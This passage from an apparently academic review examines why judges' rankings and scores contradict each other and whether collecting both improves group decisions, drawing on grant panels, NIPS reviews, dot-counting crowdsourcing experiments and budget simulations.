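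Some of the remaining 10% may come from reviewers who care more about some criteria than others. This cannot explain the 55 pairs that reviewers ranked against all four of their scores, because any weighting of those scores would favour the paper they ranked lower. These 55 are roughly 0.3% of the pairs that could have shown such a reversal, since reviewers scored both papers in 26,106 pairs and about two-thirds of reviewers supplied rankings.

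Reviewers could also mark a paper as having a fatal flaw. In 349 cases, involving 176 reviewers, a reviewer ranked a paper with a fatal flaw above one without. Shah and colleagues suggest that either the reviews were poor or the criteria could not express what reviewers thought. A reviewer might, for instance, prefer an ambitious paper with a broken proof to a correct but trivial one. Reviewers may also have forgotten details or taken less care by the time they ranked, but Shah and colleagues doubt that this explains so many cases, because the rankings otherwise matched the scores well.

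The rankings separated papers that the scores left tied, but they did not make reviewers agree with each other more. In 696 cases where two reviewers had ranked the same two papers, Shah and colleagues found about as much agreement as in the scores. They also found that when a reviewer had read both an accepted and a rejected paper, the reviewer had ranked the accepted one higher about five times out of six. When they included only the accepted papers and the best 568 rejected ones, that fell to a little under three times out of four.

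Reviewers in the Canadian grant programme did agree more in their rankings than in their scores. Tamblyn and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in reviewers' answers that comes from real differences between applications. It was 0.54 for scores and 0.59 for rankings when reviewers judged applicants' records, and 0.25 for scores and 0.38 for rankings when they judged the research plans of applicants who got through to that stage.

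Tamblyn and colleagues credit the rankings' advantage largely to reviewers having to break ties. Sorting each reviewer's scores might also have raised reliability, because it removes differences in leniency. Comparing each reviewer's order before and after the adjustments would show how much the second judgement added, but the researchers compare the adjusted order only with the raw scores.

### Surveys of personal values

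Survey researchers have compared the two formats since at least the 1970s, mostly for measuring values, the principles people use to judge what is good or desirable. Many studies find that scores and rankings put values in much the same order for the sample as a whole. The formats differ in how answers about separate values relate to each other, a question William Rankin and Joel Grube examined in 1980. In *The measurement of values in surveys*, Alwin and Krosnick used the 1980 General Social Survey, a large survey of Americans, and found that the two formats gave similar orders for the whole sample, but the answers did not group into the same underlying attitudes.

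Some of that difference follows from arithmetic. When a person ranks $n$ items, the places always add up to the same total, so an item can move up only if another moves down. If every item's place varies equally across people, the variance of the total is

$$n\sigma^2+n(n-1)\bar\rho\,\sigma^2=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \bar\rho=-\frac{1}{n-1},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one item's place and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between two items' places. For ten items the average correlation is −0.11, whatever people think. Scores behave differently, because someone who gives high marks does so for every item. If people's opinions of ten items are unrelated, and generosity varies between people as much as opinions do, the scores for any two items have a correlation of 0.5. The same opinions therefore produce negative correlations in rankings and positive ones in scores.

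In *A test of the form-resistant correlation hypothesis*, Krosnick and Alwin examined why rankings and scores give different correlations. One possible cause is respondents who hardly distinguish between items. *Scaled Paired Comparisons as an Alternative to Ratings and Rankings* reports that it is hard to stop people from giving similar scores to a whole set of popular values. Tied scores cause the same problem on a grant panel.

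Maio, Roese and colleagues (1996), in *Rankings, ratings, and the measurement of values*, had the same people rank and score 42 values, and concluded that the scores better predicted other things about those people. Many researchers had assumed that rankings were more valid because they force people to choose. Ranking 42 items is a lot of work, so the scores' advantage may not carry over to a judge choosing a top six. In 2004 Seth Ovadia proposed using both formats to get the benefits of each, and Pearce and Erosheva cite his proposal in support of their own model.

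This literature suggests that a panel that needs only a group order could use either rankings or scores. It offers less evidence about individual judges, because contradictions between a judge's ranking and scores can cancel out in the group's average.

### Contradictions as random error

If a judge's two answers are noisy reports of one opinion, some contradictions will arise by chance. Suppose the judge's opinions of two items differ by $\delta$, and the error in the reported difference has standard deviation $s$ in both formats. If the errors are normal and independent, the chance that the ranking contradicts the scores is

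$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{\delta}{s}\right)\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{\delta}{s}\right)\right],$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. The chance is 50% for two equally good items, 27% when $\delta$ equals $s$, 4% when it is twice $s$, and 0.3% when it is three times $s$. Contradictions should therefore be common between items that the judge considers close and almost absent between items far apart.

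Random error could explain the rates at which most judges on the autumn panel contradicted themselves. Even crowdworkers who judged numbers of dots contradicted themselves, although both questions had the same right answer. Random error doesn't explain the judge who put proposal 8 in the top six, unless it includes blunders such as entering the wrong proposal number.

If random error causes a judge's ranking and scores to contradict each other, the organiser should pool both answers and treat the contradiction as a sign that the judge sees the two items as nearly equal. In the worked panel, the simplest reading of Judge 3's contradiction is that they would give both A and C about 5.5. The mean scores would then be 7.83 for A, 6.33 for B and 6.17 for C, which breaks the original tie between B and C. Liu and colleagues' method deletes the pair, so it would lose this evidence.

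### Contradictions as changes of mind

A judge may also have changed their opinion between scoring and ranking. On the autumn panel, judges scored the first proposal before they had discussed the other 17, and ranked their favourites after discussing all of them. Gallo and colleagues point out that a panel's standards can shift during a meeting, and that members may agree on how to read the criteria only after some discussion. They see ranking at the end as beneficial because every proposal then faces the same standard. Judges also scored openly and ranked privately, so some may have held the same opinion all along but been reluctant to express it in front of colleagues.

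At NIPS 2016, reviewers rarely changed their scores after reading the authors' replies and discussing the papers. Shah and colleagues recommend making reviewers confirm or change each score at the end, since an unchanged score might only mean the reviewer had not revisited it. If reviewers had changed their minds without updating their scores, the rankings, which came later, were the better record of their opinions.

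Under this explanation, a joint model averages the judge's current opinion with one the judge no longer holds. The organiser should take the order from the later answer and ask the judge to revise the scores. Reassignment revises the scores in a similar way without asking the judge.

The later answer is not always better, though. On the 28-proposal panel, reviewers saw the panel's average scores before they ranked. Any reviewer who moved towards those averages put colleagues' opinions into their own ranking, and combining the rankings with the scores would count those opinions twice. The rankings would also agree more closely without containing any new judgement.

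### Contradictions as answers to different questions

Judges may instead be answering different questions when they score and when they rank. Reviewers on the 28-proposal panel scored scientific merit against stated criteria, but they ranked proposals by which ones they would like to see funded. A reviewer could think a proposal excellent and still prefer to fund a riskier one that might achieve more.

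Even with identical wording, a judge's scores and ranking could contradict each other because of the mental reference groups that Gallo and colleagues describe. A judge might score a junior applicant against other juniors and a senior applicant against other seniors, give the junior the better score, and then rank the senior higher. Gallo and colleagues also note that scoring guidance often makes reviewers deduct points for each weakness, so a promising proposal with several small faults can score badly. Reviewers might give more credit to strengths when ranking, but nobody has tested this.

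The Canadian data may show reviewers changing their standards between scoring and ranking. When reviewers judged applicants' records, early-career applicants scored 2.7 points lower than others with similar publication records, about a quarter of a standard deviation, but they were ranked no lower. This would fit reviewers holding juniors to a fixed ideal when scoring but comparing them with each other when ranking. It could also be that chairs gave some reviewers mostly junior applicants, whose ranks then depended on other juniors. The pattern did not last when reviewers judged research plans, where early-career applicants did worse in both scores and rankings.

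If judges answer different questions when they rank and when they score, a joint model has no single quality to estimate, and merging the answers obscures both. The organiser could instead use the scores to decide which items are good enough and the rankings to order those items. On the worked panel, a minimum mean score of 5 would exclude D, and the Kemeny consensus would put B first among the rest.

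Gallo and colleagues argue that scoring and ranking are different in kind, yet they combine them in a model where both depend on a single quality value for each proposal. These positions are compatible if the two tasks differ only in the errors they produce, but not if judges value different things in each task.

In one of Gallo and colleagues' invented examples, 16 judges score proposals on a five-point scale. Seven of them score proposal 2 one point better than proposal 1 but rank proposal 1 higher. The model estimates that the two are equally good and puts proposal 1 first. That is reasonable if the seven judges made random errors, but because they all contradicted their scores in the same way, they seem more likely to have applied a different standard when ranking.

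### Data that would separate the explanations

The most direct way to learn why a judge's ranking and scores contradict each other is to show the judge the contradiction and ask. A judge who had made a random error would correct one answer, which could be either. A judge who had changed their mind would correct the earlier one. A judge who had treated the ranking and the scores as different questions would keep both. Shah and colleagues recommend that conferences contact reviewers about contradictions during the review process. They could not ask the NIPS reviewers because they found the contradictions only after review had ended.

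Organisers could also ask some judges to rank the same items twice. If a judge's two rankings contradict each other as often as the ranking contradicts the scores, random error is enough to explain the contradictions. If the two rankings contradict each other less often, that would mean something else is involved. Organisers would need to leave a gap between the two rankings, because judges who remember their first answer will look more consistent than they are.

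The direction of the contradictions also matters. Random errors cancel out as the panel grows, so the item most judges score higher should also be the one most judges rank higher. If a clear majority scores one proposal higher but a clear majority ranks the other higher, the judges have either changed their minds together or answered different questions. Neither 2020 panel shows a strong case of this, because the proposals that changed places had nearly equal mean scores and both panels were small.

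Gallo and colleagues have published the anonymised scores and rankings, so anyone can check whether reviewers' contradictions moved them towards the panel's average. Such a shift would not prove that seeing the averages had changed their minds, because a reviewer who accidentally scored a proposal too low would also tend to rank it closer to the panel's view. To find out, an organiser would have to show the averages to a random half of the reviewers and compare the two halves. The same design could also test the wording of the ranking question by asking a random half of the judges to rank the proposals by scientific merit and the other half by which they would fund.

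Some recent review processes collect both rankings and scores, but from different people. ALMA, a radio telescope in Chile, has used panels whose members score proposals and a distributed system in which applicants rank each other's proposals. To compare the two systems, *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (2026) converts each panel member's scores into a ranking and counts a tie as half an agreement. Under both systems, reviewers agreed with each other more often than expected by chance. ICML 2026 combined reviewers' scores with authors' rankings of their own papers. Neither process can show whether a judge's ranking contradicts their scores, because no judge gives both. ALMA could collect the missing data by asking its distributed reviewers to also score the proposals they rank.

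## Does using both give a more accurate group answer?

Researchers have tested whether rankings and scores together are more accurate than either alone, mainly by asking people to judge numbers of dots. These tasks have a right answer to check against, unlike grant panels and paper competitions. If a group does better when its members give both rankings and scores, the improvement could come from using a second format or just from having a second answer of any kind.

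### Ranking and counting dots

Kemmer and colleagues prepared four sets of 30 images, and each image in a set had a different number of dots, from 50 to 79. Each of their 300 workers ranked two images from one set, three from another, five from the third and six from the fourth, and estimated the number of dots in every image they ranked. With all 300 workers included, each image got 20 views in the two-image task and 60 in the six-image task. There was no time limit, so some workers may have counted the dots. The estimates serve as scores, and miscalibration affects them too.

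Kemmer and colleagues tried nine ways of combining the answers and counted how many of the 435 pairs of images each one put in the wrong order. Four used only the rankings: the Kemeny consensus, the Borda count, the plurality rule (which counts first places) and Copeland's rule (which subtracts an image's losses in pairwise comparisons from its wins). Three used only the numbers: the mean, the median and the scores-only version of the distance method, which compares gaps. The joint distance method used both the numbers and the rankings. The ninth, separation-deviation, compares the group's numbers with each worker's gaps and numbers.

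The three best methods for ordering the images were the joint distance method, separation-deviation and the numbers-only method that compares gaps. Kemmer and colleagues class separation-deviation as a joint method, but their formula for it contains no rankings, so two of the three best methods did not use the workers' rankings. The joint distance method was the best of the distance methods overall, and it beat the Kemeny consensus, which is the same method without the numbers.

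The mean and the median were among the three worst methods. An image's mean depends on which workers saw it, and comparing the gaps between each worker's scores corrects for this. An organiser who has only scores can therefore improve on the mean without collecting rankings.

For the counts themselves, however, the joint method was more accurate than the mean when each image had fewer than 30 views, and less accurate from about 30 views onwards. In the six-image task, the joint method with 10 views per image was about as accurate as the mean with 30, but it got worse as Kemmer and colleagues added workers. One worker's tendency to underestimate has a large effect on an image's mean when there are few views, but these tendencies probably largely cancel out when there are many.

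### Asking for the numbers beside the ranking or separately

In *Elicitation and aggregation of multimodal estimates improve wisdom of crowd effects*, Yoo, Escobedo and colleagues (2024) examined whether the way an organiser collects the two answers matters. In the same dot task, 600 workers first ranked the images. Half of them then saw their images side by side, in the order they had just chosen, and typed a number under each. The other half saw the images again one at a time in random order, as in the 2020 experiment.

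The table gives the median Kendall's tau between a worker's ranking and the order of that worker's numbers.

| Images in the task | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers beside the ranking | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Numbers asked separately | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.28 |

Workers contradicted themselves more when they gave the numbers separately. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.31 means that a worker reversed about 35% of the pairs, compared with 9% for the judges on the autumn 2020 grant panel.

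The group results were nevertheless much better when workers gave the numbers separately. In the five-image task, the joint distance method ordered 16% of the pairs wrongly with answers from 30 of these workers, and 34% wrongly with answers from 300 workers who typed the numbers beside their rankings. A random order would get half the pairs wrong on average.

In *Theoretical and Practical Advances in Computational Social Choice and Crowdsourcing* (2021), a dissertation that covers the same experiment, Yoo attributes the difference to anchoring, the tendency to start from a reference point and adjust too little. A worker who has ranked an image too high sees it in that position and types a number to match, so the second answer repeats the mistake. In this group, some methods did not become more accurate as Yoo added workers, which suggests that the workers' errors were not cancelling out.

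Such a large difference is hard to explain by anchoring alone, though. If workers had copied their rankings exactly, their numbers would have ordered the images as accurately as the rankings did, and Yoo and colleagues report that the two halves ranked about equally well. But the numbers that workers typed beside their rankings were little better than guesses. In the two-image task, the share of workers whose numbers gave the right order was about 20 percentage points lower than in the other half. In the larger tasks, their errors clustered around the middle of the possible range, where guessing would put them.

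Part of the difference in results between the two versions may come from who took part. In the half that saw the images side by side, 65% had a four-year degree and 71% were men, compared with 43% and 59% in the other half. The other half is probably the 2020 sample, because its demographic counts in Yoo's dissertation are within three people of the 2020 study's in every category, and a table showing how well the workers' comparisons connected the images is identical in both. If so, the workers were not randomly assigned to the two versions, and the 2024 results for separate numbers are a reanalysis of the 2020 answers, not a replication.

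The two analyses also disagree about the counts. In his dissertation, Yoo found that the joint distance method and separation-deviation beat all other methods when workers gave the numbers separately, whereas Kemmer and colleagues found that the mean did better from about 30 views onward. If both analyses used the same answers, the advantage of joint methods for counts depends on details of the analysis.

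Yoo also varied the weights in the joint distance method, from five times as much on the numbers to five times as much on the rankings. More weight on the rankings tended to give more accurate counts, but no single set of weights was best for all four task sizes. An organiser who doesn't know the right answers could not have found the best weights.

### Converting the numbers works almost as well

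Yoo and colleagues also tested a much simpler way of using both answers. They sorted each worker's numbers into a ranking and counted it alongside the worker's own ranking, as if another person had given it. They then applied the Borda count, Copeland's rule and the plurality rule to the enlarged set of rankings.

When workers gave the numbers separately, the joint distance method's error was only 0.02 lower on average than that of these rules, or about 9 of the 435 pairs. The difference was largest with few workers. With all 300, the Borda count sometimes had the lower error, at 0.06 against 0.08 in the three-image task and 0.038 against 0.043 in the five-image task. The Borda count took less than a second, while the joint method took up to ten hours in trial runs. Yoo and colleagues therefore stopped the joint method after ten minutes and used the best answer it had found, so its results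 might have been slightly better with more time.

These results weaken the argument that an organiser needs a joint method to benefit from both rankings and scores. Converting a worker's scores into a ranking discards the gaps between them, but on this task that made little difference once there were enough workers.

The joint method had a much larger lead, 0.14 on average, when workers typed the numbers beside their rankings. This is probably because the Borda count gave the inaccurate numbers as much weight as the rankings, while the joint distance method gives a reversed pair far more weight than a small difference between gaps. A conversion that gives both answers equal weight is safe only if both are reasonably accurate.

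### One group giving both, or two groups giving one each

A better test of using both formats keeps the number of answers the same. Yoo and colleagues compared groups whose workers each gave both rankings and numbers with pairs of groups, one giving only rankings and the other only numbers. Every worker had done both tasks, so for the pairs the researchers ignored half of each worker's answers. They combined the answers with the Borda count in both cases.

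In the three-image task, groups of 100 workers who each gave both a ranking and numbers had a median error of 0.14. When 100 workers gave rankings and another 100 gave numbers, the median error was 0.18, even though this used the same number of answers from twice as many people. With 150 workers giving rankings and 150 giving numbers, it was 0.15. In the other tasks, smaller groups giving both answers also did as well as or better than larger groups whose members gave only one.

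This result is surprising, because a second person's answer should be at least as useful as a second answer from the same person. If the errors in one person's two answers have correlation $\rho$, the average of those answers has $1+\rho$ times the error variance of the average of two people's answers. One group giving both answers should therefore be more accurate only if $\rho$ is negative, meaning that workers who ranked an image too high tended to give it too low a number. If workers tended to make the same mistake in both answers, $\rho$ would be positive and two groups should be more accurate. Two groups also see twice as many different combinations of images, which should help them further.

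Yoo and colleagues suggest that the two formats contain complementary information that counteracts each worker's errors. They speculate that ranking is a slow, analytical task while estimating a number can be quick and intuitive, but leave this for future experiments. Errors with a correlation near zero could explain a tie between the two designs, but a clear advantage for one group requires negatively correlated errors. The workers' answers are public, so anyone could check the correlation.

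The same 300 workers supplied the data for all four tasks, so the consistent pattern is weaker evidence than four separate experiments would be. Yoo and colleagues say that other researchers still need to replicate the finding and extend it to other ordering tasks.

### The crowd within

Yoo and colleagues also suggest that the second answer helps because of an effect called the crowd within, or the wisdom of the inner crowd. The average of two guesses from the same person tends to be more accurate than one guess, because some of the error in each guess is random and partly cancels out. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler reported the effect in 2008, using questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States.

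Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, repeated that experiment with an analysis plan they had registered in advance. Among 471 students who answered all the questions twice in a row, the mean squared error was 589 for the first guess, 615 for the second and 541 for the average of the two. Averaging the two guesses reduced the error by 8% compared with the first guess alone, even though the second guess was less accurate.

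Another possible explanation for the success of joint methods is that each judge answers twice, once with a ranking and once with numbers. This could account for the improvement if a second guess in the same format also makes the group more accurate.

*How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise* (Fiechter and Kornell, 2021) tested repeated answers on a task very similar to the dot experiments. In the first experiment, 63 online workers saw between 50 and 100 asterisks for two seconds and estimated how many there were. Each worker saw six quantities ten times each, with the asterisks in new positions. In the second experiment, 62 other workers first did 12 practice rounds in which they learned the right answer after each guess.

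Fiechter and Kornell fitted the curve $a/t+b$ to the error, where $t$ is the number of answers averaged. The term $a/t$ shrinks as more answers are averaged, while $b$ stays the same. The table gives the mean squared errors, relative to the true number, that their fitted curves imply.

| | One answer | Two answers | Ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, same person | 0.140 | 0.115 | 0.095 |
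| Untrained, different people | 0.145 | 0.095 | 0.055 |
| Trained, same person | 0.026 | 0.024 | 0.022 |
| Trained, different people | 0.027 | 0.015 | 0.005 |

For untrained workers, a second answer from the same person reduced the error by about 18%, and a second person's answer reduced it by about a third. After training, the workers were much more accurate but gave nearly the same number each time. Fiechter and Kornell's statistical test favoured no gain from asking the same trained worker again, so the small gain in the table is not evidence of a benefit, though asking another person still helped.

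In the largest study of repeated guesses, *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, van Dolder and van den Assem (2018) found a similar gap between one person and several. They analysed 1.2 million guesses from competitions in which visitors to a Dutch casino chain estimated the number of objects in a large container. They split each guess's error into a part that a person repeats every time and a part that varies from guess to guess. After they removed the effect of learning, the repeated part had about twice the variance of the varying part, so $\rho$ was about 2/3. Even infinitely many guesses from one person would then be only as accurate as guesses from about one and a half people.

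Waiting between guesses can reduce the error they share. In the casino data, averaging two guesses made at the same time reduced the squared error by 16–18%, while averaging two made more than five weeks apart reduced it by about 30%. People chose their own timing, so the difference may have other causes. In Steegen and colleagues' study, a three-week delay increased the benefit when the average was compared with the second guess, but not with the first. Asking for numbers separately from the ranking might help for the same reason, by making workers rely less on their first answer.

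Repeated answers from the same person may help more with ranking items than with estimating their values, because a constant tendency to guess too low affects rankings less. *Harnessing the wisdom of the inner crowd* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2014) describes a 1932 experiment in which John Ridley Stroop asked people, some of them up to 50 times, to rank identical-looking weights. Averaging more rankings from the same person, without any numerical scores, improved the match with the true order as much as averaging rankings from different people. Because the weights looked the same, people could not remember their earlier rankings, so their errors were as independent as those of different people.

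But the crowd within cannot explain why one group giving both answers beat two groups giving one each. One person's repeated rankings did as well as rankings from several people in Stroop's experiment, and one person's repeated guesses would have done much worse than several people's in the casino data. Neither case gives a reason to expect one group to beat two. The single group's win is therefore the best evidence that the two formats do more than provide a second guess, but it is also the result that most needs replication.

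### The missing control

Neither dot experiment had a group that answered twice in the same format. When Kemmer and colleagues compared the joint method with rankings alone, the joint method used 600 answers from 300 workers, while the rankings-only methods used 300 answers. Any second answer should help unless its errors exactly repeat those of the first. The comparison therefore shows that a second answer improves accuracy, but not that it should be in a different format.

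Every worker ranked the images before estimating the numbers, so even the numbers-only methods used answers from people who had already compared the images. Ranking first might have made their estimates more accurate, in which case the experiment underestimates the benefit of collecting rankings. It might also have made their estimates less accurate by tiring or anchoring them.

A properly controlled experiment would randomly assign workers to four conditions: ranking twice, estimating numbers twice, ranking and then estimating, and estimating and then ranking. All four groups would see the same images and give the same number of answers. The benefit of using both formats would be the difference in accuracy between the mixed groups and the better of the two groups that repeated a format.

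A second format could easily fail this test if its answers are less accurate. Suppose a worker's ranking has an error variance of 1 and a repeated ranking's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the first. Averaging the two rankings gives an error variance of 0.75. Now suppose that the numbers have an error variance of 1.5 when placed on the same scale. Averaging the ranking with the numbers gives

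$$\frac{1+1.5+2\rho\sqrt{1.5}}{4},$$

which is below 0.75 only if $\rho$ is less than about 0.2. Weighting the ranking more heavily would relax this condition a little. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, comparisons derived from numbers were less accurate than direct comparisons in all seven tasks, so it is realistic to expect numbers to be the weaker format for ordering.

Some evidence suggests that changing the question helps. Yoo and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people did better when a question was rephrased in a logically equivalent way than when they were asked the same question on separate occasions. Herzog and Hertwig list several ways to make a person's errors less alike, including using different methods of assessment, waiting, and asking people to consider why their first answer might be wrong. So it is plausible that a ranking and a set of scores would have less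 similar errors than two rankings, but this research is on numerical estimates and does not compare rankings with scores.

Kemmer and colleagues cite one result from outside dot counting. In 2018 Li, Zhang and Li found that using rankings to refine ratings gave better results when a crowd had to pick out the best few items. Like the dot experiments, their study supports combining the formats but doesn't test whether adding a second format works better than repeating the first.

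### From dots to opinions

Each dot image has a true count, so a worker's answer that differs from it is an error. When judges assess grant proposals or sushi, some of their disagreement reflects real differences of opinion. Collecting more answers from the same judge will not remove these differences, and an organiser may not want to remove them.

The benefit of a second answer then depends on what the group result is for. Let $\tau^2$ be the variance of judges' real opinions of an item and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the random noise in one answer. If three jurors have the final say and their average opinion is the right answer by definition, only the noise counts as error. A second answer with independent noise reduces the error variance from $\sigma^2/3$ to $\sigma^2/6$. If the three judges instead stand in for a larger community of experts, their differences of opinion count as error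 too, and the second answer reduces it from

$$\frac{\tau^2+\sigma^2}{3}\quad\text{to}\quad\frac{\tau^2+\sigma^2/2}{3}.$$

If $\tau^2$ is twice $\sigma^2$, as in the casino competitions, the error variance falls by half in the jury's case but by only 17% in the other case.

A second answer may also have less random error to correct on an expert panel. After just 12 rounds of practice, Fiechter and Kornell's workers gained nothing from repeating their answers. The judges on the autumn 2020 grant panel also contradicted themselves much less often than the workers in the five-image task. The proposals may have been easier to tell apart than the dots, however, so this difference is not a direct measure of expertise.

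Herzog and Hertwig list as an open question whether the crowd within extends to judgements that are not quantitative. For opinions with no true answer, researchers could check how well a small panel's result predicts that of a much larger panel. They could then compare using a second format with repeating the first, as with dots, although this test would treat the larger panel's view as the truth.

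## Is a second kind of judgement worth its cost?

Asking judges for a second kind of answer usually makes the group's result more accurate, but the organiser could use that time to collect more answers in the first format or add another judge. A fair test therefore fixes the budget and compares spending it all on scores, all on comparisons, or partly on each. Two papers from 2026 report such tests in simulations. The studies with real judges discussed here record how long each format takes and how well it works, but they do not split a fixed budget between the formats.

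### When a mix wins in simulation

Fageot and colleagues tested their SCoRa model, which treats a rating as a comparison with a threshold, on 100 simulated items of known quality. A rating cost one unit of the budget, and a comparison cost one, three or eight units. If the budget is $b$ and the organiser spends a share $p$ of it on comparisons at $c$ units each, the numbers of answers are

$$N_{\text{comparisons}}=\left\lfloor\frac{pb}{c}\right\rfloor,\qquad N_{\text{ratings}}=\lfloor(1-p)\,b\rfloor,$$

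where the brackets mean rounding down. The prices stand for judges' effort, but Fageot and colleagues chose them without measuring any.

In the first experiment, a rating and a comparison each cost one unit, and the software chose items and pairs at random. Accuracy was the correlation between the estimated and true qualities. With budgets from 10 to 100,000 units, ratings alone, comparisons alone and an even split were almost equally accurate. Comparisons alone were slightly ahead, so mixing the formats gained nothing.

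Fageot and colleagues then looked for a setting that would favour a mix. They raised the price of a comparison to three or eight units and drew the qualities from a Cauchy distribution, which produces a few items far better than the rest. They also measured accuracy with a weighted correlation,

$$\frac{\sum_i e^{w_i}\,\hat w_i\,w_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i e^{w_i}\,\hat w_i^{\,2}}\;\sqrt{\sum_i e^{w_i}\,w_i^{\,2}}},$$

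where $w_i$ is an item's true quality and $\hat w_i$ the estimate. The weight $e^{w_i}$ makes mistakes about the best items count most. Finally, they used the ratings to direct the comparisons. The software estimated every quality from the ratings, then picked pairs with probability proportional to $e^{\hat w_i+\hat w_j}$, so that well-rated items came up more often.

On the worked panel, the simple version of SCoRa estimates 0.29 for A, 0.09 for B and C, and −0.31 for D from the scores alone. The software would then compare A with B 22% of the time and C with D 12% of the time, instead of 17% for every pair.

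In this setting, a mix of ratings and comparisons beat either one alone, and its advantage grew with the budget. The gain was largest with yes-or-no ratings, comparisons costing eight units each, a budget of 100,000 units, and a model that knew which of five groups each item belonged to. In that case, the weighted correlation was about 0.6 with one format and over 0.9 with a mix. The exact split hardly mattered as long as each format got at least 10% of the budget.

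The mix does better because ratings can barely separate items far above the threshold. Suppose two items lie 3 and 4 units above it and judges can only answer yes or no. In SCoRa, the first item gets a "no" about once in 400 answers and the second about once in 3,000, so the organiser would need thousands of ratings to tell them apart. A direct comparison favours the better item 88% of the time. Even at eight times the price of a rating, a few comparisons separate the two items better than the same money spent on ratings.

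The main experiments put comparisons alone at a slight disadvantage, because without ratings to guide the choice, the software picks pairs at random. Fageot and colleagues therefore ran an extra experiment in which the results of a first round of comparisons guided the choice of pairs in a second. The best result still came from starting with ratings and spending about half the budget on each format.

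Other features of the setting limit how far its results apply to a panel. An item ten units better than another counts about 22,000 times as much, and gaps that large are common at the top of 100 Cauchy draws, so the accuracy measure mostly reflects the best one or two items. The largest gain needed 1,000 units of budget per item, while a panel of three judges gives each item three scores. The simulated judges also share one threshold, so none is more lenient or strict than another, which favours the ratings.

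### Rating early and comparing late

Li, Zhang and Li's 2018 crowdsourcing method similarly uses coarse ratings to drop the clearly weak items, then rankings to refine the order of the rest. At each step, it picks the question whose answer should add the most information about the best few items for its cost, without planning further ahead.

In *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, Goldberger and Rudi (2026) developed a method for an organiser who has to pick the best $k$ items from a larger set, such as job applicants. The organiser can ask for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating of one item or a comparison of two, and the method takes later questions into account. The loss is the total quality of the true best $k$ minus the total quality of the $k$ chosen, so choosing an item that is nearly good enough adds little to the loss.

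The software keeps an estimate of each item's quality and of how uncertain that estimate is. It sets a cutoff so that, on average, $k$ items lie above it. If an item in the current selection is really below the cutoff, the error is the distance it falls short. If an item outside the selection is really above the cutoff, the error is the distance it exceeds it. The expected total error is

$$\sum_{i\in S}\mathbb{E}\bigl[(a-w_i)^+\bigr]+\sum_{i\notin S}\mathbb{E}\bigl[(w_i-a)^+\bigr],$$

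where $S$ is the current selection, $a$ is the cutoff, and $(x)^+$ is $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

For every possible rating and comparison, the software predicts how much the answer would reduce this total and divides the reduction by the price. It asks the question with the highest result, updates its estimates and repeats the process. Questions about uncertain items near the cutoff score best. If the panel in the worked example had one prize to give, a question about A and B would be worth far more than one about C and D. Near the end of the budget, the software switches to choosing questions only by how much they would immediately improve the selection, because it no longer needs to prepare for later questions.

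The software does not need an instruction to rate first. Early on, most comparisons would involve items with no chance of selection, so ratings are a better use of the budget. In an example with 40 items competing for two places, where each comparison used three units of the budget, the software spent the first half mostly on ratings. It spread them almost evenly at first, then concentrated them on the better items. In the second half, it gradually shifted to comparing items near the cutoff.

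Goldberger and Rudi warn that a criterion that rewards any reduction in variance favours ratings unfairly, a mistake they made themselves at first. A rating gives some information about the average quality of the whole set, while a comparison gives none. Learning the average reduces the uncertainty about every item, but it does not help anyone choose between them. Suppose two items have independent qualities, each with variance 10. Learning their exact average would cut each item's variance to 5, but the chance of picking the better one would still be 50%. Goldberger and Rudi correct this by letting the cutoff move with the items' general level, so that only differences between items count. The correction suits someone choosing the best few items, but not a funder with a minimum standard, who needs to know the general level.

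The simulations tested the method on sets of 10 to 160 items, with a budget of four units per item. A rating used one unit and put a random item on the right side of the threshold 75% of the time. A comparison used two or three units and ordered a random pair correctly 85% of the time. The table compares the adaptive mix with other ways of using the same budget, over 24 combinations of set size, number of places and units per comparison.

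| Spending | Loss relative to the adaptive mix |
|---|---|
| Ratings only | 1.34 to 15.9 times as large |
| Comparisons only, at two units each | about the same |
| Ratings for the first half, comparisons for the second | from 8.6% smaller to 29% larger |
| Li, Zhang and Li's method, slightly modified, up to 40 items | 1.7 to 12 times as large |

Ratings added little when a comparison cost only twice as much as a rating. When the cost of a comparison rose from two units to three, the loss grew by 57% to 167% with comparisons alone and by 43% to 88% with a mix of both, because the software could use more ratings instead. In some cases the fixed schedule did nearly as well as the adaptive one, so an organiser without the software could get much of the benefit by having judges rate first and compare later.

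The method needs some answers before it can choose the next questions, which is awkward for a panel that meets once. In simulations, asking the questions in 32 batches made the loss 5% to 8% larger than asking them one at a time, and using four batches made it 31% to 145% larger. The method also needs a good estimate of how accurate the judges are. When the judges were much more accurate than assumed, the loss was 41% larger with 80 items, and 74% larger with 160, than with the right assumption. Differences in leniency between judges did little harm, but each simulated answer came from a different judge, so these differences averaged out, which would not happen on a small panel.

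Both simulations count the effort of each answer separately. Fageot and colleagues point out that with long videos, texts or books, most of the effort goes into studying the item, and the rating or comparison that follows takes little. If a reviewer spends three hours on each of five papers, ranking the five in another 15 minutes adds less than 2% to the 15 hours already spent, and 15 minutes would not be enough to review another paper. A panel like this hardly has to choose between collecting more answers in one format and mixing the two.

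### Paintings rated and compared by the same experts

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, measured the cost of ratings and pairwise comparisons when the judging is quick. Fifteen specialists in traditional Chinese painting, five for each of three categories, judged 50 paintings per category. They first rated every painting in their category from 1 to 5 on five aspects, such as brush technique and composition, and could consult reference paintings for each score. After a two-day break, they compared 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs on the same aspects, with ties allowed.

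Zhao and colleagues turned each expert's answers into rankings and measured how well the experts agreed. Kendall's W, the first measure in the table, is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if there is no agreement.

| | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's W among the five experts | 0.697 | 0.795 |
| Correlation between two halves of the group | 0.757 | 0.836 |
| Pairs on which an expert agreed with the group's order | 69.4% | 78.7% |
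| Pairs on which all five experts gave the same answer | 28.7% | 42.4% |
| Total time | 7 hours | 108 hours |

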